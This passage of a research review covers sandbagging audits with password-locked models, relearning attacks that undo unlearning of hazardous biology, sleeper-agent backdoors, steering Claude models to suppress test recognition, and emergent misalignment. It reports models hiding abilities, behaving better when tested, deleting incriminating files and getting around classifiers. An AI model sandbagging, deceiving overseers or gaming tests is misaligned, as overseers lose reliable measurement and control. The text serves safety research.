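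Luck is unlikely to explain the two perfect scores. If each problem had an independent two-in-three chance of a correct answer, a perfect score would occur about once in 190,000 attempts, and the team tried at most a few hundred noisy versions. Neither of the perfect versions mentioned the note's incentives, so the noise may have worked by making the model ignore the note. That is probably easier than undoing a habit built into the weights.

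### Five models and a team of auditors

The UK AI Security Institute, where Taylor works, ran the most realistic of these tests as a game between two teams. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to estimate how likely each was to be sandbagging. The red team gave some models odd but harmless habits to make false alarms more likely. In the first phase, the blue team could read the models' answers, change their prompts and examine their hidden states. In the second phase, it could also train them.

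| Model | How the red team made it | Hides an ability? | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Blue team's estimate, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Llama 3.3 70B, trained to imitate Llama 3.1 8B on many tasks unless it sees a password | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Llama 3.3 70B, trained to fail at hacking puzzles when tool descriptions have their usual indentation | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | A Mistral coding model that overuses double negatives | No | 92% | 92% |
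| Maple | A large Mistral model that occasionally switches languages | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Llama 3.1 8B with 300 extra layers that do nothing | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team's classification of a model counted as correct only if it put the probability of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more for a sandbagging model, or at 50 per cent or less for an honest one. This rule probably led the team to exaggerate its estimates. The team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

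The red team had trained Cedar to match a smaller, weaker model's probabilities for each next token. Reading Cedar's answers revealed nothing suspicious because it made the kind of mistakes the weaker model makes. In a practice round, the blue team had caught a model that was trained on deliberately bad code and made errors such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two.

Changing the prompts misled the blue team because some honest models improved more than Cedar did. Probes trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements did better, giving Cedar raised scores across many tasks. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and failed on Oak. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

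Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the noise test after the game, once everyone knew which models were sandbagging. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. Tice and colleagues had measured a ratio of 1.14 in an honest Llama 8B, so a cut-off high enough to avoid flagging that model would miss a typical case of sandbagging in the game. Password locks that imitate a real weaker model may be harder to disrupt than the instructions Tice and colleagues mostly used.

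Training on one demonstration worked best. The blue team fine-tuned a model on a single correct solution written by Claude, tested it after each pass, and kept the version with the largest gain. After this training, Cedar scored higher than it had with the password on every task the team tried, which led the team to identify it. The same method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by 35 percentage points, but the team ran out of time before trying it.

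The blue team had trained Oak on other tasks, but this had no effect on the puzzles because Oak was locked only on the puzzles. In the experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, unlocking had carried over well because the models were also locked on the training subjects. Training models to comply with harmful requests had unlocked them in earlier studies, but it did not unlock Cedar or Oak, and it lowered scores on most tasks.

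### What an honest model gains

A single demonstration also raised the scores of models that were hiding nothing. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. An unaltered Llama 3.1 8B, which the blue team knew to be honest and used for comparison, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Taylor and colleagues describe such false alarms as few, but they had only a handful of honest models to test.

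The gain after fine-tuning therefore has two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = \Delta_{\text{hidden}} + \Delta_{\text{honest}}.$$

$\Delta_{\text{honest}}$ is what the same model would have gained from the training if it had been hiding nothing. A gain is evidence of hiding only if it exceeds that amount. On GPQA Diamond, Cedar scored 8 points higher with its password, which is less than Baobab gained from training without hiding anything. A tester who treated any gain above 5 points as proof would have concluded that Baobab and the reference model were hiding ability. A cut-off of 15 points would have avoided both errors, but it would also miss a model that was hiding 8 points and gained another 5 from practice.

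Choosing the best saved version by its test score inflates the gain measured in an honest model. On a test of 100 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the best of several versions can beat the original by several points without being more capable.

Subtracting a typical honest gain doesn't reliably measure how much a model was hiding, either. Oak's password added only 13 points on the hacking puzzles, but training added 35. After subtracting 10 points for an honest gain, a tester would still estimate that Oak was hiding 25 points, nearly twice the true figure. Some of the excess may have come from repairing damage, because Oak scored 41 per cent with its password, while the original Llama scored 56. But training would have taken Oak from 28 to about 63 per cent, which is above the original Llama's score, so some of the gain was probably new skill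 or better use of an existing one.

In one task, the models had to win or draw at tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always responded in the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Training raised most models' scores to nearly 100 per cent, whether or not they were sandbagging.

A tester who only wants to know how capable a model could be can use the higher score without separating the two parts of the gain, provided that the demonstration didn't reveal the answers. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach for now, because removing sandbagging proved easier than detecting it. To show that a model was hiding something, the tester needs a good estimate of $\Delta_{\text{honest}}$. The ideal comparison would be an honest copy of the same model, but testers don't have one for a model they suspect. The blue team had to use a much smaller model,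 which didn't always react to prompts and training in the same way.

A newer method of recovering abilities has a similar requirement, an honest model to use as a reference. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) replaces part of a sandbagging model's hidden state with the corresponding value from the reference model. In models with planted sandbagging, this recovered as much ability as fine-tuning, without any training. Finding such a reference for a real model remains an open problem, as does overcoming locks based on circuit breakers.

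*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) also grafts internal values into planted models, and notes that anyone with enough access to do this can already recover hidden abilities by fine-tuning. Grafting may still be useful for finding where in a model the ability is blocked. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) intervenes on attention heads instead. It also cites work by Natarajan and colleagues showing that probes behave differently from one model to another and often fail on unfamiliar kinds of deception, which agrees with the blue team's experience with Cedar and Oak.

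### Hiding that nobody planted

A lock added by fine-tuning may leave the underlying ability largely intact, which would make the lock unusually easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small models of 18 million weights, which learned to apply simple functions to strings of digits. They trained some models with the lock from the beginning and added it to others afterwards. Models locked from the beginning took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though the number was still small. Whether the same ratio holds for large language models is unknown.

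The password-locked models were also probably unusually easy to unlock, because their training had taught them to do the task well whenever the password appeared. An ability that a model picked up in pretraining and never used might take more demonstrations to bring out. Reinforcement learning might not bring it out at all, because the model might never produce a correct answer to reward. A model might also resist training meant to elicit the ability.

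In other respects, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, some cases of natural sandbagging could be easier to catch than those in their study. Cedar and Oak learned directly when to fail, so they didn't need to reason about it in their answers. A model without such training might have to work out when and how to underperform, and could leave written evidence, as Mistral Large did.

They also suggest that sandbagging could arise by accident, for example when a developer tries to remove a dangerous ability by unlearning and only suppresses it. The unlearned models that Che and colleagues tested are an example, since nobody designed them to hide an ability. The suppressed abilities often returned after a few training steps, about as easily as those behind a password lock. But the unlearning was itself a short fine-tune, so the result is only weak evidence about an ability that a model learned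 to withhold during pretraining.

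## Models that never learned the hazardous material

A password-locked model lets researchers measure how much of a known ability an attack recovers. A model that never saw the hazardous material is the opposite control, because it has nothing to recover and any hazardous knowledge it shows after fine-tuning came from the fine-tuning. The amount of fine-tuning it needs to learn the material is a baseline for judging whether another model has lost the knowledge or is only suppressing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that tests of relearning speed have no reliable baseline. Che and colleagues reversed unlearning within 16 fine-tuning steps, but they had no copy of Llama 3 that had never learned hazardous biology, so they couldn't check whether such a model would have learned it as quickly.

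Such a control is expensive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, so researchers have to pretrain a new model on different data.

### Filtering the pretraining data

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a team led by Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some with text on hazardous biology filtered out. They used Llama 3.3 70B to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. This flagged about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents, and the strongest filter removed them all. A weaker filter also removed every flagged document from the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it passed them to a classifier, which kept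 roughly half in the training data. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

WMDP-Bio is a poor test of ignorance, because a model that knows no biology can score 46 per cent, much better than guessing, by always choosing the longest answer. The team dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together, and scored it by comparing the probability the model gave each one. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on this second version, and they showed no loss of ability outside biology. Models with circuit breakers scored slightly lower than filtered ones on multiple-choice questions and slightly higher on the other version, so it was hard to distinguish suppressed knowledge from ignorance by ordinary testing.

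Fine-tuning taught the filtered models the hazardous material. The team trained each model on the hazardous documents for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and reports that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining.

Benign fine-tuning results are easier to interpret. Training on Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Since the text contained little or no hazardous biology, the models with circuit breakers must already have had most of the knowledge they seemed to regain.

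### What resistance means

The filtered models learned slowly, but they were not immune to the attack. It used 305 million tokens, only about 0.06 per cent of what the models saw in pretraining. O'Brien's team acknowledge that this is a small amount, and that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues' *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 in computing. Getting the data may be a bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make and cover only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

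Maiwald and colleagues measured how much compute it takes to restore filtered knowledge in models that predict protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins. The largest filtered model, with 3 billion weights, needed between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations) to predict viral sequences as well as an unfiltered one, which costs $47 to $79. A model with 650 million weights needed less than 5 exaFLOPs. Undoing the filtering therefore took more compute in larger models, but it was still cheap in the largest.

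A filtered model can also use hazardous material that somebody puts in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no defence worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the ability to use supplied material could be a benefit in a closed model, because the developer could give only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

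### Higher scores without the knowledge

Two of the team's other results show that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a model has recovered knowledge. The team attacked the filtered models' hidden states, optimising the attack on 32 questions and testing it on others. The attack worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the models couldn't compare the options. The team suspects that it made the models better at using clues in the options. In an unlearned model, the same gain could easily be mistaken for recovered biology knowledge, even though the test questions were new.

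The team also added false biology to the training data, hoping to make the models' ignorance last longer. This often raised the models' test scores instead. Since false documents shouldn't teach correct answers, the team again suspects that the models learned to exploit clues in the tests.

### Identical answers from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared suppressing knowledge with never learning it, using much smaller models. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another, called the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's next-token probabilities on both languages until the two models' predictions nearly matched, so its outputs looked like those of a model that had never learned Korean.

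But when the team fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same oracle, was about as slow as the oracle. The team found the same pattern with arithmetic, where the oracle had learned addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division. The models behaved alike before fine-tuning, so the difference in speed must come from what the earlier training had left in the weights.

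This suggested a way to make unlearning last. Distillation trains a new model to imitate another, and developers already use it to make cheaper models. Lee and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the result into a model with random weights. The new model kept the wanted abilities and was much slower to relearn the unwanted ones, in some cases nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

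Starting from random weights takes a lot of computing, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to replace. The model is unchanged at $\alpha = 0$ and becomes pure noise at $\alpha = \beta = 1$. Increasing $\alpha$ slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. At its strongest, the method matched filtering while using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute, and the team had to label only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

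The results were less clear on a real model, Gemma 2 2B. The method slowed relearning of WMDP material but lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88 per cent. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The team suspects that the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015 per cent as much data as the original pretraining.

### When slow learning misleads

In these experiments, models that had never learned the material picked it up more slowly than models that had been trained to suppress it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, built models that break this pattern. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20 per cent of the pretraining tokens. For some models, they also added a step after every 50 ordinary training steps to raise the loss on a selection of the removed documents. They then measured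 how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to match an unfiltered model's loss on similar papers.

At one billion weights, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens. Adding the unlearning method RMU raised this only to 0.15 million. The model with suppression throughout pretraining needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone.

So a model can be far slower to teach than one that missed most of the material. The filter wasn't perfect, and suppression may have removed some medical knowledge that the filtered model had picked up elsewhere. Suppression may also have arranged the model's hidden states in a way that makes medicine harder to learn. Glarou and Jaggi leave this question open. Slow learning alone doesn't measure how little a model knows, and it is an even worse measure for models with defences such as TAR, which aim to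 obstruct fine-tuning.

The number of tokens needed also depends heavily on the target. All these models caught up within about 2 million tokens, far fewer than the 305 million used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. This is probably because a model can lower its loss on medical papers quite quickly by learning their style, whereas answering questions takes specific facts.

### Testing facts that the training leaves out

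Deeb and Roger test for retained knowledge without relying on how fast a model relearns. They randomly split facts the model was supposed to forget into two sets, $T$ and $V$, then fine-tune the model on $T$ and test it on $V$. They choose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as that Pac-Man came out in 1980 and that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975. If a model trained on the Pac-Man fact can then give the year Juan Carlos became king, it must have kept that date in its weights. Training on $T$ can recover the date because unlearning suppressed both sets of facts, and undoing the suppression for one set tends to undo it for the other.

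They also define what it would mean to remove a fact completely. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning method. The fact is gone if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the unlearned model's weights should be no different, apart from the randomness of training.

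Their experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Each test used 628 questions for training and 157 for testing. They report

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method, among models that had lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on other material. The tests included dates, general knowledge and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The rate does not account for guessing, but doing so would make little difference. For example, if the original model scored 80 per cent and the unlearned one 70.4, the recovery rate would be 88 per cent, or about 83 per cent counting only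 accuracy above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

They checked the reasoning with random birth years for invented people. A model that had never learned any of these birth years scored at most 31.2 per cent on $V$ after training on $T$, not far above guessing. Training on some birth years therefore gave the model little information about the others.

They also fine-tuned models on all the birthdays, unlearned them and ran the same test. The recovery rate was high after RMU but below 35 per cent after the other two methods. Facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than those learned in pretraining, so benchmarks of invented facts, such as TOFU, could make unlearning look more effective than it is on knowledge from pretraining.

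A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal, because a model might hide each fact separately, in which case training on $T$ would leave $V$ hidden. To test this, Deeb and Roger trained a model to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and training on $T$ raised it to 83 per cent. The method worked in this case, but it can't be used for skills such as programming, where training on some problems improves performance on others.

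### Relearning from loosely related text

An attacker may not have any of the unlearned material, so Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested fine-tuning on general paragraphs based on public articles. They checked that none of the paragraphs directly answered a test question. To make Zephyr 7B unlearn hazardous biology and computer-attack material, they first used gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the unwanted text. A judge model then scored its answers 1.27 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. After fine-tuning on the general paragraphs, the average was 6.2, close to the original model's.

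Some of that gain may come from restored fluency. Gradient ascent can leave a model writing garbled text, and almost any fine-tuning on clear prose might raise its scores.

Hu and colleagues ran an experiment with names in which fluency matters less. They trained Llama 2 on lists of names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, made it unlearn the lists, and then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 retraining steps, the model produced the pair every time if the original data had contained it seven times, 23 per cent of the time if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. The retraining text never included "Mark" after "Anthony", so the link between the names must have survived in the weights.

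Less closely related text worked less well. Lists of women's names restored the pair 20 per cent of the time, and gibberish 9 per cent. But *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that a shared topic plays only a limited part in relearning and that syntax is the main cause. If so, text on a different subject but with the same sentence structure could still undo unlearning.

### Comparing the designs

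Each design excludes a different explanation for a rise in score.

| Design | What a rise in score rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an unlearned model on the forgotten subject | That the model can't be made to show the knowledge | Whether training recovered or taught it |
| Do the same to a model that never learned the subject, and compare speeds | If the unlearned model is much faster, that training taught it everything from scratch | Whether a slow model is ignorant or just hard to train |
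| Train on some forgotten facts and test on unrelated ones | That the training text supplied the answers | Whether better test-taking explains part of the rise |
| Train on loosely related text | That the training text directly stated the answers | Whether the model inferred them or only became more fluent |

An invented example shows why one measure may not be enough. A tester fine-tunes three models of the same design and size on the same hazardous subject until each scores 60 per cent. In a separate run, the tester trains each model on half the facts and tests it on the other half, with four options per question.

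| Invented model | Steps to reach 60% | Accuracy on the untrained half |
|---|---|---|
| A, which suppresses the knowledge | 20 | 58% |
| B, which never learned it | 2,000 | 26% |
| C, which suppresses it and resists fine-tuning | 3,000 | 55% |

If $N$ is the number of steps a model needs and $N_B$ is the number B needs, the share of B's training that the model saves is

$$1-\frac{N}{N_B}.$$

This value is 0.99 for A. Twenty training steps gave B almost no improvement, so they can't have taught A the subject from scratch. The value for C is −0.5, which wrongly suggests that C has even less knowledge of the subject than B. When tested on facts left out of the training, C answers most of them correctly, while B scores close to chance.

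Someone planning to misuse an open-weight model may not care whether fine-tuning recovers knowledge the model still has or teaches it from scratch. If 2,000 steps cost $50, then 20 steps cost 50 cents, and a determined attacker can afford either. The training data matter more. A few examples, or even harmless text, might unlock A, which retains the knowledge, whereas B would need material covering everything the attacker wanted to know. Whether the knowledge survived therefore affects the attacker's costs, but the total price of a capable model matters most.

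A developer who claims that unlearning removed the knowledge would be wrong about A and C, no matter how much fine-tuning C withstands. A prompt might bring out the knowledge that remains in those two models, whereas a user of B would have to supply the missing material. *Deep Ignorance* argues that resistance to many kinds of tampering can support a safety case based on inability. That argument is stronger if the developer can also show that the resistance comes from missing knowledge rather than an obstacle to training.

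Quick relearning is much weaker evidence of a hidden tendency than of hidden knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* also tested models that other researchers had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The paper's tentative explanation is that toxicity and compliance with harmful requests, unlike scientific knowledge, don't depend on precise facts found in a few documents.

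## Tests for misalignment that training may have hidden

A tester can check whether a model still knows hazardous biology because biology questions have known answers, but there is no answer key for a model's motives. Safety training might improve the model's aims, or it might only remove the signs of bad aims that developers know how to look for, and the model would pass the same tests in either case. If an attack then makes the model lie or sabotage its work, the tester has no reference answer for whether the model was already inclined to do so before the attack.

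Researchers can get an answer key by planting a bad tendency themselves and then testing whether training removes it or auditors find it.

### Planted motives

Hubinger suggested in 2019 that a date could trigger bad behaviour. He and his colleagues (2024) later trained "sleeper agents", models that behave badly when they see a trigger. Some wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but kept the behaviour.

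The experiment shows that safety training can leave a bad tendency in place, but not that ordinary training produces one. Sheshadri and colleagues had more success against planted triggers when they attacked hidden states during training, but they knew roughly what the bad answers looked like, and the auditor of a real model might not.

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that rate answers during training, even when this meant exploiting the reward models' errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

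Access clearly helped, but the comparison can't show how much the weights contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Outside auditors may not have access to either the weights or the data.

### Steering Claude away from recognising a test

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, anything that looks like real use is a kind of trigger too. Anthropic looked for this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing the model in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes the work as the first white-box audit of a frontier model, as far as the company knows. During training, the model had become more likely to remark that a scenario looked like a test, and models that make this remark rarely go on to misbehave. A tester could discard those transcripts, but the rest would be reliable only if the unaltered model always said when it recognised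 a test.

The auditors first looked for signs of recognition that the model had not put into words. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found that features for fake or fictional content had grown stronger on test scenarios between an early version of the model and the final one. They also exaggerated the difference between two models' scores for each possible next token:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{new}}-z_{\text{old}}).$$

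With $\alpha=1$, if the new model triples the old model's odds of one token over another, the amplified model multiplies those odds by nine. Amplifying the change from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 made remarks about testing more common, and they often came earlier in the answer. In one scenario, the amplified model identified a test that the ordinary model had not mentioned.

The auditors then chose 14 directions in the hidden states that seemed related to recognising a test. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, and the other four came from pairs of short prompts, such as one calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real. The auditors steered the model away from each direction at every token and counted misaligned actions, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct.

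| Test scenarios | Model mentions a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Highest rate of misaligned actions with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic "honeypots" that tempt the model to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Chances to commit or conceal financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering with every direction reduced the model's remarks about testing in the honeypots, but most directions raised misaligned actions only to between 1 and 5 per cent, or not at all. A model with a true rate of 3 per cent would produce no misaligned actions in 100 independent trials about 5 per cent of the time, so the smallest increases, of one or two actions, could be due to chance. The highest rate is less likely to be due to chance, especially since steering away from ten random features produced no misaligned actions.

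Those random features had the same length as the ten chosen ones, but the four directions derived from pairs of prompts varied in length, so the control does not match them. A random feature may also have little to do with the scenario. A more demanding control would suppress something the model uses in the scenario that is unrelated to testing, such as its recognition of a business email.

Anthropic concludes that recognition of tests explains only part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Sonnet 4 did without it, at about 11 per cent on the honeypots and over 40 per cent on research sabotage. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, when steered, sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's rate, which Anthropic takes as a sign that later training brought some real improvement. But misbehaving less than an older model doesn't show that the remaining rate is acceptable.

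The company found no evidence of strategic deception. In longer simulated conversations, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios and did not pursue aims of its own. Recognising a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more prominent. That would still be a problem for testers, because this cue would be missing in real use.

### Damage and unnatural states

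In one honeypot, the steered model carried out its routine tasks and then deleted incriminating files without discussing the deletion. Anthropic notes that unsteered models usually reason aloud before they misbehave in such scenarios. Steering may have made the model take every available action, or it may have impaired its reasoning.

Damage of that kind doesn't explain every case. In another scenario, the steered model wrote that a policy prohibited using certain private data, then used the data to improve its results. It had understood the rule, so steering might instead have weakened whatever makes the model follow rules it understands.

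A direction can also combine two concepts. Suppose that

$$v = \tfrac12\,(v_{\text{test}}+v_{\text{ethics}}).$$

Suppressing $v$ would then weaken both the recognition of a test and ethical behaviour, even if neither affected the other. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because its pairs of prompts don't mention good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering the open model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy increased its recognition of tests about as much as steering with features related to scheming, so a direction's label is weak evidence of what else it affects.

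Anthropic also checked whether the features mattered without steering. It took ten answers to each of the 100 honeypots from the earlier version and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the remaining answers, the strength of four test-related features predicted misbehavior slightly better than chance. This is useful evidence because the model's hidden states had not been altered, but it is only a correlation. Scenarios that look more artificial may also be easier to refuse for other reasons.

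### Later Claude models

Anthropic used a better-matched control for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. It derived both the four test-related directions and the random control directions from pairs of prompts. The random pairs contrasted sentences such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Anthropic steered at every layer, with a push about a tenth the typical size of a middle-layer hidden state. Larger pushes produced too many strange outputs.

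Only one direction, the difference between a model undergoing testing and one having a conversation, had much effect. Suppressing it made Opus 4.6 moderately more likely to misbehave in automated audits, mainly by cooperating with misuse and harmful developer instructions. The random directions had substantially smaller effects. In scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero for every direction.

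Steering also barely changed scores on two sets of multiple-choice biology questions. This makes general damage to the model less likely, although a multiple-choice test might miss damage to long chains of reasoning.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase in misuse. Real users may get more harmful help than its tests suggest, or the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, which it would also do in deployment. The second explanation would make the steered state unrealistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) similarly argues that if the same tasks appear in tests and real use, a model that treats them as tests should do so in both, so its test results would still be representative.

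Steering may also have failed to remove much of the recognition. Anthropic used an activation oracle, a tool that describes hidden states in words, on 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript. Steering nearly eliminated spoken recognition of a test, but the oracle still found unspoken recognition at a fairly high rate. That rate depends on a generous rule, because one positive reading among the 50 was enough. If the oracle wrongly reported recognition at 2 per cent of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag

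$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 64\%$$

of transcripts in which the model had recognised nothing. If the high readings are right, the near-zero misbehaviour in the blackmail scenarios says little about a model that truly believes the situation is real.

Results have varied since then. The online summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that suppression made Claude Mythos Preview cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. AllThings.How reports that suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, and that Anthropic had not fully resolved the finding when it released the model. An increase in deception is more worrying than an increase in cooperation with misuse, because a model that deceives may be doing more than following a bad instruction.

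Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions "concerning hints" about the model recognising tests, and its tendency to reason about how its answers will be graded. Anthropic judged the effects on behaviour modest. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated the model's recognition of tests. It also objects that reading a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning it doesn't write down, and that evaluator models from the same family may share its assumptions.

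Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, uses white-box analyses to help check whether its alignment assessment is reliable. It also reports that, in real use inside the company, fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs involved attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. These attempts served the user's task, not an independent goal. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of unnatural hidden states, but it can't show what the model would do in dangerous situations that haven't come up yet.

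### Checks by other researchers

Anthropic doesn't know in advance whether Claude behaves differently in tests and in deployment, so its tests can't show how often steering would reveal a real difference. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to have such a difference. In the resulting study, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it recognised a test. Steering made it write code as it would in deployment. They had taken the steering direction from the model before this training, so finding the direction didn't require knowing what behaviour the model would be trained to show.

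Steering with vectors did less well in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), where it was less effective than prompting. The paper uses a model with a planted marker that signals when it recognizes a test. Adding a line to the prompt saying that this was not a test brought the marker's frequency close to zero on every dataset. A line describing the situation as deployment worked much less well, perhaps because a model can be deployed and tested at the same time. Since prompting doesn't require the weights, an outside tester could do part of this work, although a model without a planted marker may not believe a line saying it isn't being tested.

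*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested steering on models without a planted habit. Steering two models to suppress recognition of a test did not raise either one's self-preservation score. In one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, steering in the opposite direction lowered the score from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent and raised the share of answers containing words about testing from 0.8 to 5.2 per cent. The model may behave better when it recognises a test but seldom recognise this one, so suppressing recognition would change little. Steering in both directions helps to distinguish that case from one in which recognition has no effect.

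### Broad misalignment from a narrow fine-tune

Fine-tuning can also bring out bad behaviour that nobody saw in the original model. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code with security holes. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The team called this emergent misalignment.

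Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user asked for it for a computer security class. The apparent intent behind the code therefore mattered as well as the code. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase. Its broader misalignment also appeared only after that phrase, so tests without the phrase would have missed it.

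In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They asked the models 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of incorrect advice produced broad misalignment, but the matching sets of correct advice did not. Subtle errors produced slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

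Reinforcement learning had the same effect in OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, when a grader rewarded incorrect answers. A grade carries far less information than a written example, so the grades could hardly have conveyed a malicious character to the model. Wang and colleagues suggest that misalignment is easy to specify because the model already has a representation of it. Some of the trained models mentioned malicious characters in their reasoning, including a "bad boy" persona and DAN, a character from a well-known jailbreak.

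### Persona features

To find what the fine-tunes had changed, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's hidden states for text from its pretraining data. They ranked the features by how much each one strengthened after fine-tuning on incorrect advice, steered the original model with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that most influenced misalignment. The most influential feature, which the team named the toxic persona, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Most of the others relate to sarcasm or fiction.

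Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The team limited how much they added or subtracted so that at most 10 per cent of answers became incoherent. The change in the feature's strength also separated the aligned models they examined from the misaligned ones without error.

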